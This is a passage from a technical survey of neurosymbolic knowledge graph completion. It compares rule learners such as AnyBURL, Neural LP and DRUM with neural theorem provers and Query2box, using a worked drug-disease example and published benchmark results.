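The comparisons above use Markov logic to represent rules, which makes rules look weaker than they are. AnyBURL mines large numbers of rules and ranks each candidate by the most reliable rule that predicts it. It performs on a par with the best embedding models, according to *Why a Naive Way to Combine Symbolic and Latent Knowledge Base Completion* (Meilicke, Betz and Stuckenschmidt, 2021). On FB15K, AnyBURL alone did significantly better than RUGE, which combines rules with embeddings. The best Hits@10 for embedding models on FB15K-237 rose from 40–43% in 2018 to 50–55% by 2021. ExpressGNN's 60.8%, from 2020, is well above that range, which is another reason to doubt it.

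Meilicke and colleagues examined single questions to see where rules and embeddings differ. For the question of what contains the city of Darwin, AnyBURL ranked Australia first with a confidence of 0.66 and gave every alternative less than 0.04. It could infer the answer because Darwin is the capital of the Northern Territory, which is in Australia. ComplEx ranked six Australian states ahead of Australia, probably because their vectors resemble that of the Northern Territory. Embeddings did better when the evidence was weak and scattered. The physicist Michael Fisher studied at King's College and worked at Leiden University. Each fact supports a rule predicting that King's College employed him, with a confidence of about 8%. AnyBURL uses only the stronger of the two rules and ranked King's College tenth. ComplEx combined the evidence, and its average rank for King's College over six training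 runs was 1.5. Without the two facts, the average rank fell to 68.

Their combination reverses the order of INS-ES. AnyBURL proposes the top candidates, and the embedding model only reorders them. The new ranking uses a weighted average of the two models' scores, with a separate weight for each relation and direction. The two models train independently. The combination outperformed both of its inputs for every model and dataset in the study, which suggests that rules can account for most of what embeddings get right. *RulE* (2022) also adds a rule score to an embedding score at the end, but it learns vectors for rules, entities and relations together. It reports better results than embedding, rule-based and hybrid methods on FB15K-237, WN18RR and YAGO3-10, a benchmark from YAGO.

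A rule-based filter misses different candidates than an embedding-based one. AnyBURL matches the conditions of its rules against stored facts only, so on the drug graph the rule that uses `assoc` would never propose d2, and the embedding model could not add it afterwards. d2 would reach the list only if AnyBURL had also learned a rule that uses the vaguer relation `linked`.

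## Neural theorem provers: proofs that match symbols by similarity

AnyBURL misses d2 because its rules match only identical symbols. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) introduced the Neural Theorem Prover (NTP), which lets a rule about assoc use a fact about linked, but lowers the proof's score more the farther apart the two relations' vectors are. NTP also trains those vectors through the proofs, so it is a jointly trained system.

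### Backward chaining

The NTP takes its structure from backward chaining, the algorithm behind the programming language Prolog. Unlike the forward chaining in UniKER, it starts from one statement to prove, the goal, and searches for facts that support it. With the rule treatedBy(T, D) ← assoc(T, P) ∧ interacts(P, D), proving treatedBy(t, d1) takes four steps:

1. Compare the goal with every stored fact. None matches, because the graph holds no treatedBy facts.
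2. Compare it with the head of every rule. It matches treatedBy(T, D) if T stands for t and D for d1. Logicians call this operation, finding values for variables that make two atoms identical, unification.
3. Replace the goal with the conditions of the rule, which are now assoc(t, P) and interacts(P, d1).
4. Prove the conditions in order. The fact assoc(t, p1) matches if P stands for p1, and the other condition then becomes interacts(p1, d1), which is in the graph.

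The search alternates between "or" and "and" because any one fact or rule is enough to prove a goal, but every condition of a rule must hold. The search fails for d2, as a lookup does.

### Scoring a proof

The NTP turns this search into a neural network with three kinds of module. The "or" module tries to match a goal with every fact and rule head, and the "and" module proves the conditions of a rule one after another. Both rely on "unify", which compares two atoms slot by slot. The modules pass along the variable bindings made so far and a score that starts at 1.

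Binding a variable costs nothing. Where both slots hold a name, "unify" computes the similarity of the two vectors **a** and **b**, which in Rocktäschel and Riedel's experiments is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖**a** − **b**‖).

Identical symbols have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between two symbols' vectors grows. A proof's score is the minimum of its similarities, and a goal's score is the maximum score among its proofs up to a set depth. Minimum and maximum are the "and" and "or" of Gödel logic.

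Suppose that the vectors of linked and assoc are 0.36 apart, which makes their similarity 0.7, and that all other pairs of different symbols have a similarity of at most 0.1. The best proofs are then:

| Goal | Facts in the best proof | Similarities | Score | Truly an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treatedBy(t, d1) | assoc(t, p1), interacts(p1, d1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | yes |
| treatedBy(t, d2) | linked(t, p2), interacts(p2, d2) | 0.7 and 1 | 0.7 | yes |
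| treatedBy(t, d3) | assoc(t, p1), interacts(p1, d3) | 1 and 1 | 1 | no |

The NTP finds d2, which a lookup misses, but ranks it below the false answer d3. Training cannot fix this, because a symbol is always at distance 0 from itself, so a stored fact always matches with a score of 1.

The 0.7 also differs in meaning from the 0.7 that the link predictor gave assoc(t, p2) in the earlier example. That score was for one disease and one protein. This one is for two relations, so it applies to every linked fact in the graph, including those for proteins that have no real association with the disease. Entities can also match by similarity. If d1 and d2 had a similarity of 0.8, interacts(p1, d1) would stand in for the missing interacts(p1, d2), and the best proof for d2 would run through p1, giving the right answer but the wrong protein in the explanation.

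Even so, P always stands for a named protein, and a person can see which facts and rules the highest-scoring proof used. The mechanism is therefore hybrid, although every comparison takes place in vector space.

### Learning vectors and rules from proofs

To train the NTP, Rocktäschel and Riedel hide a stored fact and have the network prove it from the rest. The loss is −log(score) for the hidden fact and −log(1 − score) for corrupted versions of it. Because the score takes the minimum within each proof and the maximum across proofs, each example adjusts only one similarity, the weakest in the best proof. If the graph also stored treatedBy(t, d2), the best proof of that fact would score 0.7, and the training step would move the embeddings of linked and assoc closer together.

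The NTP can learn rules in the same way. The user supplies a template such as

#1(X, Y) ← #2(X, Z) ∧ #3(Z, Y),

where #1, #2 and #3 are vectors that start at random and change during training. Afterwards, one reads each vector as the nearest known relation, and the lowest of the three similarities serves as the confidence of the rule. If the vectors end up near treatedBy, assoc and interacts with similarities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, the confidence is 0.85, and d1 and d3 both score 0.85. So the NTP, like pLogicNet, can learn to distrust a rule but not a stored fact.

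Training starts slowly from random vectors because which proof scores best is at first mostly luck. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore also trained a variant, NTPλ, in which the prover and ComplEx learn the same vectors at the same time. Only the prover makes predictions at test time.

### Results on four small graphs

The Countries graph has 244 countries, 23 subregions and 5 regions, and the task is to predict a country's region. In version S1, a system can use the country's subregion. S2 removes that information, so the system has to use the regions of neighbouring countries, which are not always in the same region as the country itself. S3 also removes the neighbours' regions, so the system has to use those of the neighbours' neighbours. Measured by area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect, the plain NTP scored 90.8, 87.4 and 56.7 on the three versions, and ComplEx scored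 99.4, 88.0 and 48.4. NTPλ beat ComplEx on all three and recovered the rule required for each, with confidences of 0.90, 0.63 and 0.32. The plain NTP was unstable, with standard deviations of 12 to 18 points across ten runs.

The other graphs are Kinship (relations among members of the Alyawarra people of Central Australia), Nations (relations between 14 countries) and UMLS (biomedical concepts). None has more than 135 entities. The table gives MRR.

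| Graph | ComplEx | NTP, as published | NTPλ, as published | NTP, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| UMLS | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The last column comes from *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* by Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019), who include both inventors of the NTP. They found that a fault in the 2017 evaluation code had inflated the scores. They did not recompute ComplEx or NTPλ on these graphs, so it is hard to say how much of the 2017 claim that the prover beats ComplEx on three of the four graphs still holds. The claim was already weak on Nations, where NTPλ led on Hits@3 (0.89 against 0.84) but not on MRR.

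### Cutting the number of proofs

Prolog drops a proof at the first mismatch. In the NTP almost nothing mismatches completely, so the network has to include nearly every proof up to the depth limit. On the drug graph, treatedBy(t, d2) has 30 proofs, five from comparing it directly with the stored facts and 5 · 5 from matching the two conditions of the rule. In Rocktäschel and Riedel's example of a graph with 1,000 facts, one such rule produces 1,000,000 proof scores, only one of which contributes to training. As a shortcut, they keep only the K best matches for the first condition.

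Only the best proof of a goal affects its score, so the Greedy NTP (GNTP) of Minervini and colleagues avoids comparing the goal with every fact. Similarity falls steadily with distance, so the best-matching fact is the one with the nearest vector, which fast algorithms can find. For a goal that a single fact can prove, this gives the same score and training signal as comparing all the facts. GNTP also tries only the rules whose heads are nearest to the goal, a heuristic that could miss a good proof. With another change, called attention, GNTP builds each rule vector as a weighted mix of the vectors of known relations, so that training has fewer numbers to learn.

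These changes allowed GNTP to run on WordNet. On WN18 it matched ComplEx, with an MRR of 0.942, and on the harder WN18RR it scored 0.434 to ComplEx's 0.440. The benefit of proofs is clearer on FB122, a part of Freebase with 9,738 entities. On the test facts that follow from known logical rules, GNTP scored 0.977 and ComplEx 0.887, although neither system had access to the rules. On the remaining facts, GNTP scored slightly lower than ComplEx (0.313 against 0.329).

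GNTP's explanations vary in quality. For the statement that Congo is part of Africa, its best proof (score 0.995) inferred the statement from the inverse stored fact, that Africa has Congo as a part. Another proof (0.787) used a learned rule that an instance of something is part of it, which is false in general. It applied this rule to the stored fact that Congo is an instance of "African country" and matched "African country" to "Africa" by similarity.

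Conditional Theorem Provers (CTP) reduce the number of rules instead. Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, replaced the fixed list of rules with a small network that takes the vector of the goal's relation and produces the vectors of a rule for proving the goal. Given treatedBy, a well-trained network would output vectors near treatedBy, assoc and interacts. On Nations, CTP needed two rules for each goal, whereas the NTP needed sixty. CTP's MRR was 0.709 on Nations, 0.764 on Kinship and 0.852 on UMLS, compared with 0.645, 0.759 and 0.857 for GNTP with attention.

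The more demanding test was CLUTRR, a collection of invented family trees in which a system has to infer how two people are related. Minervini and colleagues trained on trees with two to four links and tested on trees with up to ten. Most of the neural networks they compared lost accuracy quickly as the trees grew, while CTP stayed much more accurate. CTP fitted the training examples almost perfectly in under 300 steps, but GNTP never did, despite careful tuning. Minervini and colleagues suspect that GNTP is hard to train because it selects only the top few rules.

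### Right answers without the rule

Selecting only the best proof causes trouble in the original NTP too. In *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, De Jong and Sha (2019) planted a known rule among five relations in artificial data. They gave the NTP three rules to train, all from the correct template, and checked whether training turned any of them into the planted rule. This happened in 48% to 58% of runs when the planted rule had one condition, but in only 2% to 4% when it had two. The NTP still told true facts from false ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

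The reason is that two kinds of proof compete. Suppose the prover is being trained to prove assoc(s, q) for a disease s and a protein q, and the graph stores linked(s, q). The prover can match the two relations directly, or it can use a template with one condition, #1(X, Y) ← #2(X, Y), which could come to mean assoc ← linked. If the random vectors give the direct match a score of 0.3 and the rule 0.2, the direct match wins. Training then raises the score of the direct match and never updates the rule's vectors.

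The 0.7 that recovered d2 is a shortcut of this kind, and it reduces accuracy somewhat. Similarity is symmetric, so a prover that relies on it counts assoc facts as evidence for linked just as strongly as it counts linked facts as evidence for assoc. A rule works in only one direction, which is better when one relation is vaguer than the other.

De Jong and Sha tested this explanation by moving the starting vectors of the most promising rule halfway towards the correct relations. This raised the share of runs that found a two-condition rule from 0% to 90%. Starting with more rules hardly helped, since even with fifty, only 6% of runs found the two-condition rule. Their remedy is to train on the best two proofs of each kind at once, counting direct matches as one kind and each template as another. This raised the success rate to 92% on two-condition rules. On three-condition rules it reached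 38%, or 64% with the best three proofs of each kind.

They also planted rules with exceptions. This is a useful test because gaps and errors in a graph can make a sound rule look unreliable. When the conclusion followed from the two conditions 80% of the time, the improved version found the rule in 82% of runs. At 70%, it found the rule in only 34% of runs. The original NTP never exceeded 4%. All these datasets are tiny, and the prover was always given the correct template, so real graphs are likely to be harder.

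### What a similarity score should satisfy

Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, examined the scores themselves. They list four properties that soft matching should have:

- Two programs that are logically equivalent should give the same score.
- A detour through an intermediate symbol should never raise the score of a proof.
- One symbol should be able to lie between two others, as grey lies between white and black.
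- Every proof should be able to receive a training signal.

The NTP has only the third property. Suppose white and grey have a similarity of 0.5, grey and black 0.5, and white and black 0.25. Matching white with black directly gives 0.25, but going through grey gives min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, which violates the second property. The first property fails with the same similarities. Suppose that one program states "everything is equal to itself" as a rule, and another lists the facts equal(white, white), equal(grey, grey) and equal(black, black). For the goal equal(white, black), the rule gives 0.25, but the list gives 0.5 because the goal also matches equal(grey, grey).

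No choice of vectors can fix this as long as a proof's score is its lowest similarity. For the detour to score no higher than the direct match, white and black would need a similarity of at least 0.5, and then grey would no longer lie between them. If the similarities are multiplied instead, the detour scores 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the direct match.

Their own system, DeepSoftLog, therefore multiplies similarities and computes the probability that at least one proof holds, instead of taking the best one. It extends ProbLog, a version of Prolog with probabilities. The programmer chooses which symbols match softly, and random starting vectors give nearly all pairs a similarity close to zero. On Countries it did better than the earlier provers:

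| Version | NTP | GNTP | CTP | DeepSoftLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| S2 | 87.4 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 97.7 |
| S3 | 56.7 | 87.7 | 94.8 | 97.9 |

When Maene and De Raedt put the minimum and maximum back into DeepSoftLog, its score on S2 fell from 97.7 to 23.7. This drop probably exaggerates the harm of using them, because the NTP and GNTP use both and score around 90 on S2.

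Better scores take a lot of computation. Two proofs of the same goal often share a fact, so the system can't just add their probabilities, and the exact calculation is #P-hard, which means no efficient algorithm for it is known. Keeping only the best few proofs is faster, but Maene and De Raedt concede that it brings back the problem that de Jong and Sha found.

The product leaves the score of d3 at 1 · 1 = 1. In ProbLog, a programmer could attach a probability of 0.4 to the fact interacts(p1, d3), which would reduce the score of d3 to 0.4. That probability would have to come from outside the proof, for example from a link predictor.

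### Exact matching with a learned search

Some later systems return to exact matching and use embeddings to decide where to search. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system in which a network uses everything that remains to be proved to assign a probability to each possible next step, including giving up. The probability of a proof is the product over its steps, and the score of a goal is the sum over its successful proofs. Training rewards proofs of true statements and penalizes proofs of false ones. On the Family graph of kinship relations, the system needed 12,334 grounded rules, whereas a method that builds the groundings in advance needed 181,095 to reach proofs three steps deep.

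DeepProofLog would have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses on the drug example. It can't match assoc with linked, so it would find d2 only if it had a rule connecting the two. But it can learn to abandon the goal interacts(p1, d3) even though the fact is in the graph, which would lower the score of d3. To learn this, it would need training examples that label d3 as a wrong answer, and errors in the graph aren't labeled that way.

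The prover adjusts the scores of a trained RotatE model. This raised MRR from 0.968 to 0.986 on Family, but only from 0.833 to 0.834 on WN18RR, the larger graph. The WN18RR figures are not comparable with GNTP's 0.434, because Jiao and colleagues ranked each answer against only 200 random alternatives. They also report that DeepSoftLog does not scale to either graph.

*High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its model learns from earlier searches which rules tend to lead to a proof. Guiding backward chaining with this model sometimes shortens the search by a factor of ten or more. *SoftReason* (2026) instead makes forward chaining differentiable, for reasoning over images and other perceptual data. It replaces "and" with a t-norm and combines the different ways of reaching a conclusion with a smooth version of "or". Facts supplied as known start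 with high confidence, so a false one like interacts(p1, d3) would initially be trusted in this system too.

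## Neural LP and DRUM: learning rules as matrix products

Neural LP and DRUM follow every path of a given length at once by multiplying matrices, whereas much of the work on neural theorem provers went into limiting the number of proofs. Both systems match symbols exactly, as Prolog does, and training determines how much weight each chain of relations gets.

### Following a relation by multiplying

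The six entities of the drug graph are ordered t, p1, p2, d1, d2, d3. The disease t becomes the row vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with a 1 in its own position. Each relation becomes a 6 × 6 matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if the graph stores that relation from entity i to entity j, and a 0 otherwise. The matrix M_assoc has one 1, in row t and column p1. M_interacts has three 1s, at (p1, d1), (p2, d2) and (p1, d3).

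Multiplying the vector of t by M_assoc gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is the vector of p1. Multiplying this by M_interacts gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which marks d1 and d3. So the product

v_t · M_assoc · M_interacts

returns the same answers as a lookup, and the body of any chain-shaped rule becomes a product of matrices, one per condition. The entries count paths, so a drug that interacted with two proteins of t would get a 2.

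*TensorLog* (2016) used this idea to build a database that reasons by differentiable operations, so gradient training can tune the weights of its rules. Inference time grows only linearly with the size of the database. Cohen, Yang and Mazaitis (2017) compiled TensorLog queries into standard neural-network software and handled hundreds of thousands of triples. But TensorLog learns only the weights, so someone has to supply the rules.

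### How Neural LP learns the rules

A system that has to find the rules itself could give every possible rule body its own weight and score an answer by adding up the weights of the rules that reach it. FB15K-237 has 237 relations, however, so for each relation that a rule might conclude there are 237³, or about 13.3 million, bodies with three conditions. Neural LP, the system of Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, puts the weights on the relations at each step instead:

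(Σₖ a₁ₖ · Mₖ) · (Σₖ a₂ₖ · Mₖ) · …

Here a₁ₖ is the weight of relation k at the first step, a₂ₖ its weight at the second, and so on. Three steps need only 3 · 237 = 711 weights. At each step, the system follows all relations at once, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose that for questions about treatedBy, training has arrived at weights of 0.6 on assoc and 0.4 on linked for the first step, and 1 on interacts for the second. Starting from t, the first step gives p1 a value of 0.6 and p2 a value of 0.4. The second step passes these values on, so d1 and d3 score 0.6 and d2 scores 0.4. Multiplying out the formula recovers the rules behind the scores:

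- 0.6: treatedBy(T, D) ← assoc(T, P) ∧ interacts(P, D)
- 0.4: treatedBy(T, D) ← linked(T, P) ∧ interacts(P, D)

Neural LP finds d2 although assoc(t, p2) is missing, because it can use the stored fact linked(t, p2) instead. If that fact were missing too, d2 would score 0. The weight of 0.4 applies only to questions about treatedBy, whereas the similarity in a neural theorem prover applies to every question and in both directions. The false answer d3 ties with d1 because Neural LP, like pLogicNet and the NTP, can't learn a lower weight for an individual stored fact.

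The mechanism is hybrid because the intermediate values belong to named proteins, and the integration is joint because the weights are trained on whole chains. Neural LP has no entity embeddings. It learns a vector only for the relation in the question and feeds it to a recurrent neural network, which works through a sequence step by step and outputs the weights.

Multiplying a fixed number of matrices would make all rules the same length. To avoid this, Neural LP stores the result of every step, lets each step start from a weighted mix of the earlier results, and takes a weighted mix of all of them as the answer. Training raises the log scores of known answers. Yang and colleagues put three quarters of the training triples into the matrices and used the rest as questions, because learning rules would help little if the system could look up each answer directly. On an artificial task, following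 a list of compass directions across a 16 × 16 grid, Neural LP accurately learned rules with six to eight steps.

### Why DRUM adds several products together

As a side effect, the compact formula gives weight to every combination of the relations it uses. Suppose a family graph supports two rules, that the sister of one's father is an aunt and that the wife of one's uncle is an aunt. The first step needs weight on sister and wife, and the second on father and uncle. If each weight is 0.5, all four combinations get 0.25. One of them is the rule that the wife of one's father is an aunt, though she is usually one's mother.

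Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) prove in *DRUM* that no choice of weights avoids this. Any two learned rules of the maximum length are linked by a chain of other rules, with one condition changing at each step, and every rule in the chain has at least the confidence of the weaker of the two. So if the model learns two correct rules with three conditions each and none in common, it also learns at least two other rules.

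DRUM adds up several products, each with its own weights. One product can then represent the rule about the father's sister and another the rule about the uncle's wife, without mixing them. The confidences of all possible rules form a tensor, a table with one axis per condition. Neural LP's formula is a rank-one approximation of this tensor, and DRUM's is a low-rank one. With as many products as there are rules, DRUM can represent any set of rules exactly. To allow shorter rules, it adds an artificial relation that links each entity to itself. Its recurrent networks read each rule in both directions, which helps them learn, for example, that "wife of" never follows "father of".

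On the drug question the extra products change nothing, because the two rules share their second condition and one product already represents them exactly.

Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students, who didn't know which system had produced which rules, to mark the first wrong rule in each system's ranked list. For the relation "father", Neural LP's list had two correct rules before the first error and DRUM's had five. For "sister" the counts were three and ten, and for "uncle" both had six. DRUM also ranked answers better on the same family graph, with an MRR of 0.95 against 0.88 for rules of up to three conditions. With a single product, DRUM scored 0.91, so the extra products account for about half of the gain.

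### Judging rules on an incomplete graph

Traditional rule miners score rules by counting rather than by training. The confidence of a rule is the share of its predictions that the graph already contains, so a rule that predicts true but missing facts gets a low confidence. For example, the rule assoc(T, P) ← linked(T, P) makes one prediction on the drug graph, assoc(t, p2), which is true but missing from the graph, so the rule's confidence is 0.

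The effect of missing facts depends on their pattern. If a relation's facts are missing at random, all rules that conclude it lose about the same share of their confirmed predictions, so their order stays the same. Uneven gaps are worse. *Rule Learning from Knowledge Graphs Guided by Embedding Models* (Ho, Stepanova et al., 2018) describes a graph that mostly records male chief executives, which gives high confidence to a rule that chief executives are men.

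AMIE usually handles this with a variant called PCA confidence, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the graph already has some other value for the same entity and relation. If a graph lists no home for Alice, predicting one does not lower a rule's confidence.

RuLES, the system of Ho and colleagues, asks a link predictor for a second opinion. It scores a rule r as

μ(r) = (1 − λ) · confidence(r) + λ · (average plausibility of the new facts that r predicts).

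The plausibility of a fact comes from an embedding model that RuLES trains first and then freezes. It is the average of two inverse ranks, one for the subject among all possible subjects and one for the object among all possible objects, leaving out stored facts. With the link predictor's scores from the drug example, assoc(t, p2) ranks first both ways, so its plausibility is 1. At λ = 0.3 the rule's score rises from 0 to 0.3. (In practice RuLES also requires a minimum number of confirmed predictions, which the tiny drug graph can't supply.)

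Ho and colleagues give an example where this reverses the ranking of two rules. One rule says that people live where their employer has an office, and the other says that married people live together. On their graph, the first has a confidence of 3/6 and the second only 1/3, though the second is clearly better, since companies have offices in many cities. If the average plausibilities are 0.1 and 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the scores become 0.3 and 0.57.

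The system builds rules one condition at a time and keeps an extension only if the score improves. It can also learn rules with exceptions, which Neural LP and DRUM can't express. One rule it found is that people are citizens of the country where they graduated, unless the university is a research institution.

To test RuLES, Ho and colleagues hid 20% of the facts in two graphs and measured what share of each rule's new predictions were among the hidden facts. On Wiki44K, a part of Wikidata, the ten best rules by plain confidence had an average precision of 0.638. Adding TransE raised this to 0.863, and adding SSP, an embedding model that also reads text descriptions of the entities, raised it to 0.932. With the 50 best rules, the gain almost vanished (0.670 against 0.675), and precision generally fell at λ values of 0.4 and above. The hidden facts were a random sample, so the experiment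 doesn't reproduce the uneven gaps that motivated the method. An embedding model trained on the same graph would probably also learn its bias, which may be one reason SSP did best, since it had access to outside text.

RuLES is a clear example of pre-integration. *Iteratively Learning Embeddings and Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2019) instead describes a method that trains rules and embeddings together so that each improves the other.

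Neural LP and DRUM handle missing facts in yet another way. DRUM trains only on known facts, so it never counts a prediction as an error because the graph lacks it. But the training questions come from the same graph, so uneven gaps would affect the learned weights too.

AnyBURL relies on counting and uses no embeddings. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe how it starts from a random path of facts, such as "Ed speaks Dutch", "Ed lives in the Netherlands" and "Dutch is the language of the Netherlands". It replaces the names with variables to get the rule that people speak the language of the country they live in. It also keeps rules that retain some names, such as "people who live in Germany speak German". Each of these has its own confidence and works even if the graph doesn't list Germany's languages.

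AnyBURL doesn't correct confidence for missing facts. It smooths its estimates and accepts rules with a confidence as low as 0.0001, so a rule that looks weak because facts are missing can still contribute if no better rule applies.

AnyBURL does correct for a different distortion by requiring different variables in a rule to stand for different entities. For example, a rule might say that X is married to Y if X and B have a son in common and B's spouse is Y. If B can be the same person as X, the rule mostly repeats that spouses are married, and its confidence is misleadingly high. Meilicke and colleagues tested the requirement on WN18 with rules that had a confidence of at least 0.5 and at least 100 correct predictions. It cut the number of rules from 2,004 to 215 and raised Hits@1 from 0.739 to 0.938.

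### Do the extracted rules explain the predictions?

Researchers often present the rules extracted from a model such as Neural LP as an explanation of its predictions. In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022) argue that this is usually unjustified, and they check formally whether it holds for Neural LP. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to DRUM in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*. A set of extracted rules is sound if, on any graph, it derives only facts that the model predicts, and complete if it derives all of them. It is faithful if it is both sound and complete.

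The model accepts every fact that scores above a threshold β. The standard extraction method computes each rule's confidence from the weights and keeps the rules above a second threshold, γ. With the weights of the drug example and β = 0.7, the model rejects d1, d2 and d3, which score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. A fourth drug, d4, that interacts with both p1 and p2 scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 because the model adds up the paths, so the model accepts it.

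If γ is also 0.7, neither rule qualifies, because their confidences are 0.6 and 0.4. The extracted set is then sound but incomplete, since it does not explain d4. If γ drops to 0.5, the rule with assoc qualifies, but it also derives d1 and d3, which the model does not predict, so the set is unsound.

Wang and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Keeping γ at or above β guarantees soundness but not completeness. For some DRUM models, no set of ordinary rules is faithful, because the model counts matches while an ordinary rule needs only one. In one of their examples, a model predicts flu for anyone who has had contact with at least two flu patients, and no ordinary rule can express "at least two". The earlier analysis of Neural LP also found that suitable settings ensure soundness but not completeness.

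Wang and colleagues trained DRUM on 12 graphs taken from FB15K-237, WN18RR and NELL-995 (which a program extracted from web pages), and used four values of γ for each, with β equal to γ. The extracted rules never accounted for more than 6.25% of the model's predictions, and in five of the 48 cases they accounted for none.

One repair is to extend the language of the rules. In the drug example with β = 0.7, three rules reproduce the model exactly:

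- The drug interacts with two different proteins that have an assoc arrow from the disease (0.6 + 0.6).
- The drug interacts with two different proteins that have a linked arrow from it (0.4 + 0.4).
- The drug interacts with a protein of each kind, which may be the same protein (0.6 + 0.4).

Wang and colleagues' algorithm can extract a faithful set of rules from any DRUM model, but the number of combinations makes it too slow for most practical uses. A faster version extracts sound rules that explain every prediction on one graph. It took less than three minutes on each benchmark, but the rules can be long and hard to read, and they may not cover predictions on a different graph.

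The other repair is to simplify the model. In a variant called SMDRUM, each product takes the maximum over paths instead of their sum, so the number of matches no longer matters. SMDRUM still adds the products together, so a faithful set of rules can be very large. MMDRUM also takes the maximum across the products, so a faithful set consists of all rules whose confidence exceeds β. But MMDRUM can't represent a rule with two separate conditions on the same pair, such as "someone who was born in a country and lives there is a citizen of it".

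The simplification lowers performance slightly on some graphs and substantially on others. MMDRUM's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within two points of DRUM's on all four FB15K-237 graphs. It was 6 to 14 points lower on the WN18RR graphs, and on one NELL graph it was 31.9 against DRUM's 85.4. On the family graph, MMDRUM scored higher than DRUM (93.1 against 89.4).

AnyBURL scores a candidate by its best rule, which also serves as the explanation, much as in MMDRUM. RuLES also predicts with its rules, and the embeddings only influence which rules it keeps. This matters for interpreting a comparison by Ho and colleagues, who applied the top 20 rules from each system to the family graph and found a precision of 0.72 for RuLES and 0.53 for Neural LP. They tested Neural LP's extracted rules, which may behave quite differently from Neural LP itself.

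### Link prediction, from Neural LP to TUNSR

*Towards Unified Neurosymbolic Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor called TUNSR. It starts at the entity in the question and spreads step by step to neighbouring entities. It keeps two scores for each entity it reaches. The first depends only on the relations along the way, as in Neural LP and DRUM, and the second also uses embeddings of the entities. A learned weight combines the two. Afterwards, an algorithm extracts rules from the first score.

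The table gives filtered MRR.

| System | FB15K-237 | WN18RR | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 0.24 | 0.435 | Sadeghian and colleagues |
| DRUM, up to two conditions | 0.250 | 0.435 | Sadeghian and colleagues |
| DRUM, up to three conditions | 0.343 | 0.486 | Sadeghian and colleagues |
| Neural LP | 0.237 | 0.381 | Lin and colleagues |
| DRUM | 0.238 | 0.382 | Lin and colleagues |
| AnyBURL | 0.342 | 0.454 | Lin and colleagues |
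| ComplEx-DURA, an improved ComplEx | 0.371 | 0.491 | Lin and colleagues |
| RED-GNN, a graph neural network | 0.374 | 0.533 | Lin and colleagues |
| TUNSR | 0.389 | 0.558 | Lin and colleagues |

DRUM's low-rank formula accounts for little of its lead over Neural LP in the upper rows. On FB15K-237, Neural LP's rules had at most two conditions, and DRUM gains only 0.01 with the same limit. Most of the improvement appears when DRUM allows a third condition.

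The two sets of figures for DRUM also disagree. Lin and colleagues' 0.238 on FB15K-237 is close to the original result for rules with two conditions, but their 0.382 on WN18RR is below both original figures, so rule length can't be the whole explanation. The handling of ties may also contribute, because every entity that no path reaches scores exactly 0, and ranking the correct answer first among tied entities raises the MRR. It's therefore unclear whether DRUM matches AnyBURL or falls well short of it.

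AnyBURL learns quickly, reaching a Hits@10 of 68.6% on YAGO3-10 after 200 seconds, and 800 more seconds added only 0.4 points. On FB15K-237, it gains about two points by blocking predictions that link two entities already connected in the training graph, because the benchmark's test set contains no such links. Research on AnyBURL continues, for instance in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (2026). The survey *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) finds little research showing that rule learning with embeddings beats rule learning without them.

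Rules have a clearer advantage on entities absent from training, because embedding models have no vectors for them. When Yang and colleagues removed every training triple that shared an entity with the test questions, TransE's Hits@10 on FB15K fell to 0.48%, while Neural LP still reached 73.28%. DRUM did slightly better than Neural LP in similar tests, with 29.13% against 27.97% on FB15K-237.

Purely symbolic rules can also be applied to new entities. On four graphs from FB15K-237 with new entities, Lin and colleagues report MRRs of 0.363 to 0.439 for RuleN, a symbolic rule learner, and 0.333 to 0.410 for DRUM. TUNSR scored higher than both on all four graphs, with 0.375 to 0.474. TUNSR's scores also depend on entity embeddings, so the rules extracted from it explain its predictions only partly at best.

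## Query2box: answering a logical question entirely in vector space

Query2box turns a question into a box, a region of vector space, and returns the entities whose points lie in or near it. Neural LP and DRUM pass values from one named entity to the next, so a person can see that p1 or p2 carried the score to a drug, but Query2box never computes which proteins lie in between. It also trains on both whole questions and single triples, which makes it one of the purest cases of a neural mechanism with joint integration.

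### From a point to a box

Query2box builds on GQE (graph query embedding). *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues, 2018) introduced GQE for questions such as which drugs target the proteins associated with a disease, the 2p query from the drug example. GQE represents a question as one vector. It starts from the disease's vector, multiplies it by a trained matrix for each relation in turn, and uses a small neural network to merge branches joined by "and". The best answers are the entities whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's vector. The computation grows in proportion to the number of conditions, whereas trying every possible protein, disease or other unknown can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

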